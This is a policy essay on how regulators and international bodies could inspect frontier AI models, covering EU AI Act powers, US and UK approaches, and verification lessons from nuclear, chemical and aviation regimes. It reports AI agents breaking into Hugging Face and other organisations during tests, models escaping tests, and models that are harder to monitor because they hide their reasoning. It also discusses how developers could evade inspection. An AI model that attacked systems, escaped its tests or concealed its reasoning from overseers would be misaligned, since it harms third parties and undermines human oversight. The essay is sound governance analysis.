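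The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office request access to a model's weights, source code, and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access may include everything the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

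On paper, the AI Office can demand more access than the companies have offered voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, withholds details of its models' architecture from METR, but the AI Office could learn them from the source code. The office could also run a biological-risk test with the safety filters off, then check whether the weights it tested match those used to serve customers.

A developer could read the inspectors' questions and train its next model to pass, so the regulation also lets the AI Office order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. This protects the test only if the developer obeys, since inspectors working on its computers may find it hard to confirm that no other program is keeping a copy.

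The list of possible forms of access does not include earlier checkpoints or records of the training run. Inspectors who wanted them would have to request them as documents or argue that they are parts of the model needed for the evaluation. A developer could dispute either approach, which would take time. Apollo Research has pointed out that problems visible earlier may be hidden in the finished model.

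The Commission may also have difficulty finding experts. Before appointing one, it must consider whether the candidate shares owners or staff with AI companies, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically disqualify a candidate, but a strict reading would exclude much of an already small field, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have usually learned by working with the developers.

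A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence so far points to a violation.

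### Searching an office

EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 added a set of powers that lets officials enter buildings. These powers cover AI systems, meaning finished products, but not models as such, and the separate rules on general-purpose models include no right of entry. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the new powers apply when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model. They should therefore cover a chatbot that a frontier developer builds on its own model. They also cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

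*Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows officials to enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and record the answers. They may seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. If someone obstructs them, the member state must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not decide whether the investigation is needed or demand the AI Office's case file.

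These inspection powers are similar to those that competition authorities use in dawn raids, but they cover only premises "located in the Union". Officials could search a developer's office in Dublin but not the data centre in Texas where it trained the model. They could still find useful evidence in Dublin, such as emails about a test that the company never reported, and order the company to preserve documents.

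### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some later accounts date the requests to the end of August or the start of September, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

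Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The Commission required developers of some of the most advanced models to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about that data and copyright. Most of the companies therefore received questions that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

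These requests were probably legally binding, though their title, "Simple request for information", leaves slight doubt. Under the rules on AI products, a company has no duty to answer a simple request, although the AI Office can fine it for a misleading answer. The rules on models are separate, however. Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, and Christoph writes that a developer can be fined for not responding.

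On 6 November, the AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

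Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained to journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so the regulator would need access to complete logs to find such incidents.

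In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This problem is one of the main threats to the Commission's future inspections, and OpenAI has reported it in the written reasoning of its Astra model.

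The companies' answers arrived on 24 November. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal investigations in December or, if it needed more time, in January 2027. According to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The powers to examine weights and source code have therefore not yet been publicly tested.

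### Models that nobody has released

The case has exposed a weakness in the AI Act that matters a lot for catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply to a model that is still being tested, because the Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who offered a compromise. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge this in court.

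Even if the Commission wins, the official's version would let it act only after a model escapes. It could fine a developer for the consequences of a badly isolated test but could not require better isolation beforehand. This power would be of little use against a model that could do irreversible harm the first time it escaped.

A stronger argument for the Commission is that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from development. If a developer is working on a more capable version of a model already on the market, poor control of its tests might breach that duty. Newsit reports that Bloomberg's sources described the incidents similarly, as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this reading, inspectors could examine a company's precautions before anything went wrong, but no court has ruled on it.

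According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must also tell the Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk. This gives the AI Office some warning, but the office relies on developers to declare their models. It has no meters in data centres or register of chips with which to discover undeclared models. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes, which an agreement between rival states might most need to cover.

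According to Uuk, civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained in a November 2026 open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The AI Office would need more people to do this. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a new whistleblower tool, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes. The tool could be valuable because an employee may know about a model that the company never declared.

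### The United States and Britain

The US government has sought early access to models but has not acquired powers comparable to the EU's. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump delayed signing after industry objected.

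Thirty days is enough time to run many tests on a finished model but short for a deeper assessment, since METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Congress would have to pass a law to fine companies that refuse to cooperate, because an executive order directs federal agencies and can't create fines by itself.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. It proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost about $91 million, much less than the EU's maximum for a big developer. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless the current one passes it first.

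The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already test frontier models under agreements with developers, but neither has a legal right to access a model. This testing has produced valuable evidence, including the UK institute's finding that Astra can solve much harder problems than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning. However, the developer decides what to provide, and outside testers of Astra received only incomplete summaries of its reasoning. Unlike either institute, the AI Office could demand the original reasoning text.

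Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that wants help may show government testers an unfinished model months before any law requires it to, and its engineers may speak more openly than they would to an investigator who could fine the company. But voluntary access is weakest when it is most needed, because a developer with something to hide can decline.

The White House Accord also relies on consent. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. Each of these could catch mistakes that the others miss. But the controls, auditor and committee all belong to the company or work for it, and the accord is not legally enforceable. If an auditor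 found that a company had ignored a dangerous test result, the accord would give the government no new power to see the evidence or stop the release.

US states have focused on disclosure and on auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not give officials the right to test models. The state would learn quickly about incidents that a developer recognised but, like the Commission, would have trouble detecting those the developer missed.

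Two California bills took other approaches. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. A 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct. Neither approach gives public inspectors access to a model. Both could still help, because evaluators currently negotiate their terms with the companies they assess, and a public register would make it harder for a company to hire an auditor with a record of poor work. SB 813's approach is riskier, because a certificate that protects a developer in court gives the developer a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

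### What international bodies can see

National testing institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph notes that its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. These members are developing common methods for testing models and documenting the results. The network has no right of its own to see a model, so it can learn only what its members obtain from developers and are free to share. China is not among the members named here.

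The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess published research and report each year. Its remit excludes military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other groups together to discuss policy. Neither body can question a developer or examine a data centre. The panel could help states agree on what the risks are, which they would need to do before agreeing on what to inspect.

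After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US government calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese network during a test, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and explain what it was doing to stop it. Beijing would have no way to check this, because the channel carries only what each government decides to send. Each government would also have to learn of the incident in time. The Commission's experience suggests that this is far from certain, even where the law requires developers to report incidents.

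The EU is also seeking international rules for AI. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss worldwide rules with Congress, but expected progress to be slow. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. The open letter to EU leaders also asked them to support Canada's proposal for a new international board.

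### When the evidence is in another country

Most of the evidence about the leading American models is in the United States, so the EU has to obtain it through the developers. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the Union before it offers a model there, which gives the AI Office someone to send its demands to. The AI Office can then require the developer to provide remote access to the model, wherever its weights are stored.

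If a developer refuses to give the AI Office the weights of a model on an American server, the AI Office can't send inspectors to the server or ask American police to seize it. It can fine the company and restrict the model in Europe. Whether this works depends on how much the company values European customers. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU will probably cooperate, but one that has built a dangerous model only for its own use, or for its own government, would lose little by refusing.

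The AI Office also has no good way to confirm that the model it inspects remotely is the real one. A dishonest developer could connect inspectors to a safer version and keep the real model elsewhere. Signed hardware records could make this harder, but the tools are not ready for the largest models. EU national authorities can carry out inspections for the AI Office in their own territory, but the Office would need a similar arrangement with the United States to visit an American data centre.

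Such an arrangement looks unlikely under the current US administration. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission therefore has to consider possible American retaliation before it uses its strongest powers, even when it has the legal right to use them.

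### Whether one audit could serve several governments

Developers would prefer not to be inspected separately in every country, and few governments have the staff to carry out their own inspections. Christoph suggests that regulators elsewhere could build on the EU's work if it produces information they can use in their own systems. He also warns that it might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains little information about safety.

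The law limits what information the EU can share. Information that officials collect under their powers over AI products may be used only to enforce the AI Act. In formal proceedings against model developers, the Commission must generally protect business secrets. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over 80 alleged incidents, would probably like to see what OpenAI told the AI Office about the number of incidents, but he may have to get those answers from OpenAI himself.

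Regulators can share conclusions and methods more easily than evidence. The AI Office could publish that a model failed a particular test, and another government could run the same test. A developer could also give several regulators the same file, with a hash to show that nobody had altered it, or the same signed test result from a secure enclave.

The result would still have to be recent enough and cover what the second government needs to know. Regulators could solve much of this problem by agreeing in advance on which tests to run, what access testers get and when results expire. The network of testing institutes is well placed to work out these terms.

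An audit that satisfies one government may not satisfy another. Britain might accept a competent EU audit of an American model because Britain and the EU have similar aims and know each other's scientists. China would have less reason to accept it, especially if European officials depended on access that an American company controlled. It would probably want its own experts to help choose the tests and watch them run, and the United States would want the same for Chinese models.

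## What could an international inspectorate do, and what would states accept?

If China and the United States each want their own experts present when someone tests a model, they have to settle who employs those experts, what they may look at and what happens if they find something wrong. Nuclear and chemical treaties have dealt with these questions for decades, and many of their methods would work in a data centre. Getting the two governments to agree is harder than adapting these methods, and by December 2026 neither had accepted foreign inspection of its AI industry.

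### How nuclear and chemical inspectors work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

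The work starts with bookkeeping. Each plant measures its nuclear material and sends the agency an itemised list of what it has, in what form and where. Inspectors take their own measurements and calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but inspectors measure 517 kg. Someone may have taken the missing 3 kg, or measurement error may explain the gap, since a 1% error on 520 kg is about 5 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so small percentage errors matter at a large plant. Compute accounting has the same weakness, and nuclear inspectors have never relied on accounting alone.

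IAEA inspectors leave behind cameras and seals. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it doesn't keep the container shut. Inspectors can also demand access at short notice to resolve a suspicion, as the blog Continuations notes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) attributes much of the system's success to cross-checking. The agency compares what its inspectors find with what the state reports and with outside information, such as scientific papers and tips from other governments, so a false declaration has to be consistent with all of it to escape notice.

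The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors, can also carry out challenge inspections. Any member state can request one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. Because the site may be an ordinary chemical plant with trade secrets, the rules provide for managed access, which lets the plant cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers that have nothing to do with the accusation. The plant must then make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

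The convention gives states a strong power to request challenge inspections, but no state used it in the first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't request these inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally.

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, without an international body. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked every truck that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

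| Method | Possible use for AI | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for material | Counting chips and adding up their computation | Small runs within the margin of error |
| Seals and cameras | Sealing server cabinets and network links between visits | What the chips inside are computing |
| Challenge inspection | Visiting a suspected data centre | Files that the operator deleted before the visit |
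| Watching the factory gate | Checking equipment and data traffic that leave the site | A stolen secret that fits in someone's head |
| Collecting public information | A shared database of model releases, chip shipments and incidents | Anything nobody has published |

Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools and rated each equivalent by technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon it could start. A public database rated well because a research group could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA already has such a system for nuclear news, which gathers new material twice a day and takes between five minutes and an hour of each analyst's time. Voluntary reports by developers rated in the middle. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware rated low because no existing organisation could demand one.

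These are one researcher's judgements, but the tools that could be used soonest do depend on what people choose to disclose, so they would be least useful against a state that was hiding something.

### Who inspects, and how much is enough

The Alva Myrdal Centre has a database of 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements among many states, an international body did the inspecting in 47% of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this is because two governments can organise mutual visits more easily than a hundred can, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

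International bodies also carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, and they used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The database doesn't measure how many violations each arrangement would catch, so it can't show which works better. It does suggest that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably start with the two countries inspecting each other. Chennery and colleagues recommend direct government oversight of AI companies in the near term, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

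Governments can't use a database to decide how many inspections to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes the early 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Scientists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake using seismographs, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

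Suppose seismographs had recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have had a 7% chance. Inspectors could have improved those odds by choosing sites cleverly, but neither three nor seven inspections would have made detection close to certain. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept.

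Opponents of the ban could also exploit that doubt. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity makes a weaker seismic signal, so they could argue that no number of inspections was enough, however hard it would have been to dig the cavity unnoticed. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, because someone will always be able to describe another way to hide a training run.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

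Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted every file in the building would find nothing missing.

Nuclear material also has a physical signature. Detectors can measure its radiation, and particles wiped from a wall can show years later that a plant enriched uranium beyond the declared level. But a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used for weather forecasting. Inspectors can learn how a chip was used only from records made at the time or from the resulting model.

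Most uses of AI chips are legitimate. The same cluster might train a medical model one week and a cyberweapon the next, so inspectors who find the hardware learn little about its purpose. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop advanced AI on commercial infrastructure around the world (Fortune, 2026).

The newsletter Regroup Playbook concludes that these differences make nuclear-style verification nearly impossible, which seems right for models that have already spread but too pessimistic for large training runs. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to see and have one purpose, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A frontier training cluster is a large industrial site whose chips come from very few suppliers. According to Mint's *Pressing pause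 on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, only one company sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who develop frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to close this gap, since 100 experts at $1 million each would cost only $100 million a year. It would be harder to stop inspectors from leaving for a company they had inspected. The OPCW already loses expertise because it limits service to seven years. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their methods, because AI capabilities change within six to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work.

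### What aviation does better

Civil aviation offers a less adversarial model. More than 50 countries met in Chicago in late 1944 to negotiate rules for international flights. The United States wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. The countries never fully settled this dispute and left market access to later deals between pairs of countries, but they agreed on shared technical standards for matters such as weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

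The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has maintained international aviation standards since 1947. They now fill 19 annexes, and national regulators enforce them. An AI body on this model could agree on how to test AI systems for weapons risk or how to isolate an AI agent during a test, and leave disputes over chip exports to other negotiations.

Regroup Playbook especially recommends aviation's approach to accidents. Pilots and airlines can report mistakes and near misses without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, though regulators still punish gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. AI developers currently have an incentive not to report problems. California is suing OpenAI over alleged incidents, which gives the company's lawyers reason to prefer that staff write down as little as possible. A protected reporting channel could reveal more of the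 small failures that come before a large one.

Aviation standards work partly because almost nobody gains from a crash, whereas a state might gain a great deal from secretly training a prohibited AI model. Similar standards for AI therefore seem well suited to preventing accidents, including many in which AI agents escape from tests, but poorly suited to catching a government that means to cheat.

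### Inspecting one declared training run

Daley describes a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. A technical secretariat governed by both countries would check the declarations. No such body exists, and some of the tools it would need haven't been demonstrated on a frontier run. A hypothetical inspection can still show what its staff would do.

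Suppose a company plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, the training run will use about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agreement prohibits training on certain biological data and requires a weapons-risk test before anyone uses the model.

The company sends a declaration to its government, which passes it to the secretariat. The declaration lists the site, the chips' serial numbers and the planned computation, and includes hashes of the training data and code. The secretariat compares the serial numbers with the chip manufacturer's sales records.

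A month into the training run, inspectors visit the site with a random list of chips to find. They check the seals on the network cabinets and collect the camera footage. The operator has closed off one hall because it is used for military work. Under managed access, the inspectors stay out of that hall but trace the cables outside it to confirm that no fast connection links it to the training cluster.

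The secretariat picks segments of the training run at random. A computing cluster that both countries trust re-runs them and searches the data used in them for prohibited material.

When training ends, the model takes the secretariat's secret test inside a secure enclave and scores below the danger threshold. Inspectors then question it freely for a day and follow up on any strange answers.

Inspectors choose 15 people from the staff list and interview each alone. They ask what each person worked on, how often training stopped and whether anyone used an early checkpoint before the test.

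**Report.** Back at the secretariat, analysts estimate from the electricity records that the run used 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 6 × 10²⁴ more than the company declared. Several engineers had mentioned that chips kept failing, and that after each failure they went back to the last checkpoint and repeated the lost work. The restart logs show that this repeated work used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The remaining 2 × 10²⁴ is about 3% of the total, which is well within the error of an estimate based on electricity but is also enough to train a smaller model. In their report to both governments, the analysts describe the run as consistent with the declaration and state the unexplained amount.

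| Evidence | Who holds it | What the inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and serial numbers | Manufacturer and secretariat | Which chips should be at the site |
| Electricity records | Data-centre operator and power company | Roughly how much the chips computed |
| Checkpoints, data and code | Developer, and the trusted cluster during a check | Whether the sampled work matches the declaration |
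| Weights | Developer, and the enclave during a test | The test score and the answers to their own questions |
| Test questions | Secretariat | Everything |
| Knowledge of daily work | Individual employees | What those employees are willing to say |

No single organisation holds all of this, which makes forgery harder. If the operator altered its own electricity records, for instance, they would no longer match the power company's bills. This protection is much weaker in a country where the government controls both companies, and inspectors there would need their own meter.

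### What an alarm would mean

Inspectors will sometimes report a violation where there isn't one. Suppose they check 2,000 training runs, 5% of which break the rules. They detect 90% of violations but also raise a false alarm about 5% of the honest runs. Of the 100 violations, 90 cause an alarm. So do 95 of the 1,900 honest runs. The chance that an alarm indicates a real violation is therefore

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

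or about 49%. A government that retaliated after every alarm would punish an innocent party slightly more often than a guilty one.

If a follow-up inspection is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first inspection's errors, a second alarm would raise the probability of a violation to about 94%. But requiring two alarms before anyone acts would reduce detection from 90% to 81%. Repeating the same measurement would add little, because software inefficient enough to cause one false alarm would probably cause another. Inspectors who got the first alarm from a power meter should therefore follow up with interviews or by re-running some of the work.

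The result also depends on how likely cheating was before the alarm, and rivals won't agree about that. If Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that a Chinese company is cheating, an alarm should raise its estimate to 89%. If Beijing thinks the chance is 1%, the same alarm should raise its estimate to only 15%.

Inspections that find nothing are more informative here. Only ten of the 1,815 runs without an alarm are violations, so a clean result reduces the chance of cheating from 5% to about 0.6%. With these error rates, a routine inspection would be much better at reassuring a rival than at proving guilt. (If most cheating happens at sites that inspectors don't know about, it wouldn't be very reassuring either.)

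### Acting before the run ends

Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model still provides information, but too late to serve as a warning. In the example above, if inspectors visit on day 30, take three weeks to analyse the evidence and two more for a follow-up, and the governments then deliberate for two weeks, they finish on day 79, 11 days before the run ends. Copying a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection then takes about four and a half hours.

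The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens while the facts are still unclear. They could, for example, require a temporary pause. The company could save a checkpoint and resume later, so it would lose time but no work. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips would cost about $1 million a day, and a ten-day pause would add 11% to the computing bill. With a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest company would face one pause in every 20 runs. That seems bearable, although a rival might try to cause false alarms to slow the company down.

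Daley suggests a graduated response to a likely violation, which could begin with closer inspection and lead to states suspending access to each other's markets. Inspectors can establish facts, but governments would have to impose these penalties. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. An AI agreement with the same procedure would have no reliable way to punish its two most important members. Each would instead rely on its right to withdraw and resume its own programme.

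Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that continuously monitors power use, chip exports and cloud computing, with on-site inspections to investigate anomalies. A sufficiently large anomaly would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would need to accuse another. Because the measurements are so poor, inspectors would visit many innocent sites, but an automatic visit would also be less of an insult than one demanded by a rival.

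### Proposals for a new body

OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in spring 2023, and the UN secretary-general soon supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that within a year many people instead expected a collection of overlapping institutions, because AI raised too many different problems for one body. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* makes a similar case against a single UN agency. That objection is weaker against a body that deals only with catastrophic risk.

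Calls for stronger arrangements grew in 2026. At the UN General Assembly in September, Turkey proposed a convention on AI, while Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has published the most detailed recent plan for a body that could start quickly. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes an organisation that would set safety standards and certify countries whose laws meet them. It wouldn't send inspectors into companies. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards, an idea from Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023).

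His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. It assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly and puts those that don't on a grey list or a black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries because a mistake could bring huge fines and cut off their access to dollars.

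An international AI body could require countries to strictly supervise AI systems that build their successors and to make developers accept outside evaluations. Anyone can read a country's laws, so the body could easily tell whether a government had adopted the rules. To check whether companies followed them, it would use information that developers agreed to share and data from the firms that supply computing power. Trager thinks governments could create the body within months.

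He may be right about the speed, but a country can have excellent laws and enforce them badly, and the body would have no inspectors to find out. Its trade sanctions also might not work on the countries that matter most. The United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). FATF's penalties hurt because banks need dollars, and no group of smaller countries has comparable power over the United States. Trager answers that other countries control essential supplies, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory. They could use this leverage, but most also depend on the United States for defence.

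Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. Whether it is depends on what each expects from winning. If a reckless race would probably ruin both sides, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. Inspections that assured each side of the other's restraint might then be enough to sustain it. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

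Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for frontier AI licensing in an address to the Security Council on 23 September. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it acts, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for a violation. Bengio also said "The race is not a law of nature," rejecting the companies' claim that competition gives them no choice.

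MIRI wants world leaders to be able to halt or limit AI development, because it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Its plan relies on counting and tracking chips, and it favours new chips designed only for inference. In October, a group of researchers published a separate proposal centred on inference-only chips. For perhaps ten years, factories would make these instead of chips that can train frontier models. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that people could keep using existing models during the pause. Inspectors would have to watch millions of older chips that could still train models, but once those were gone, they would no longer have to work out what each data centre was computing.

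| Proposal | What states would accept | How anyone would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager | Common standards in national law | Review of laws, data from computing suppliers | Good laws that nobody enforces |
| Martin and Kelly | Mutual limits on frontier development | Verification and independent audits | Both rivals have to see restraint as in their interest |
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI | A licensing authority | That authority would have great power |
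| MIRI | A halt or limit on large training runs | Chip tracking, inspections, monitoring of use | Large economic cost and intrusive checks |

These proposals could be adopted in sequence. A standards body could begin with agreed definitions and incident reports, and governments could add inspections later if they wanted stricter limits. The danger is that governments would treat the easier first stage as sufficient.

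### Objections in Washington and Beijing

The usual objection in Washington is that an agreement would restrain only the United States. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* claims that nobody could inspect AI progress in China, because AI emits no gas for satellites to detect and no inspector could check companies under an authoritarian government. The inspectors at Votkinsk are a fair reply to the second claim, since the Soviet Union was authoritarian too. But Dossier has a point about vague promises. Inspectors can't verify a commitment to "pace" innovation, though they could check a rule about declared training runs above a fixed size.

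The politics are difficult even if the checks work. President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, but overriding a veto takes 67 votes. Consenting to a treaty also takes 67, and the president must then choose to ratify it. Wiblin expects more support for stronger controls on chip exports to China, and thinks these would improve America's bargaining position if it ever wanted a treaty.

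China has less incentive to accept limits that preserve an American advantage. Freezing each country's computing capacity would keep the United States about five times ahead. A cap on the size of each training run would constrain the United States more, because it has more chips. The two governments could therefore both support "limits on compute" but disagree about which ones.

Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, adds that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026, so either side could fear that it would lose its position if it slowed first. He sees some hope in China's concern for social stability. An AI system that hacked state institutions would threaten the government as well as the public, which gives Beijing its own reason to want controls.

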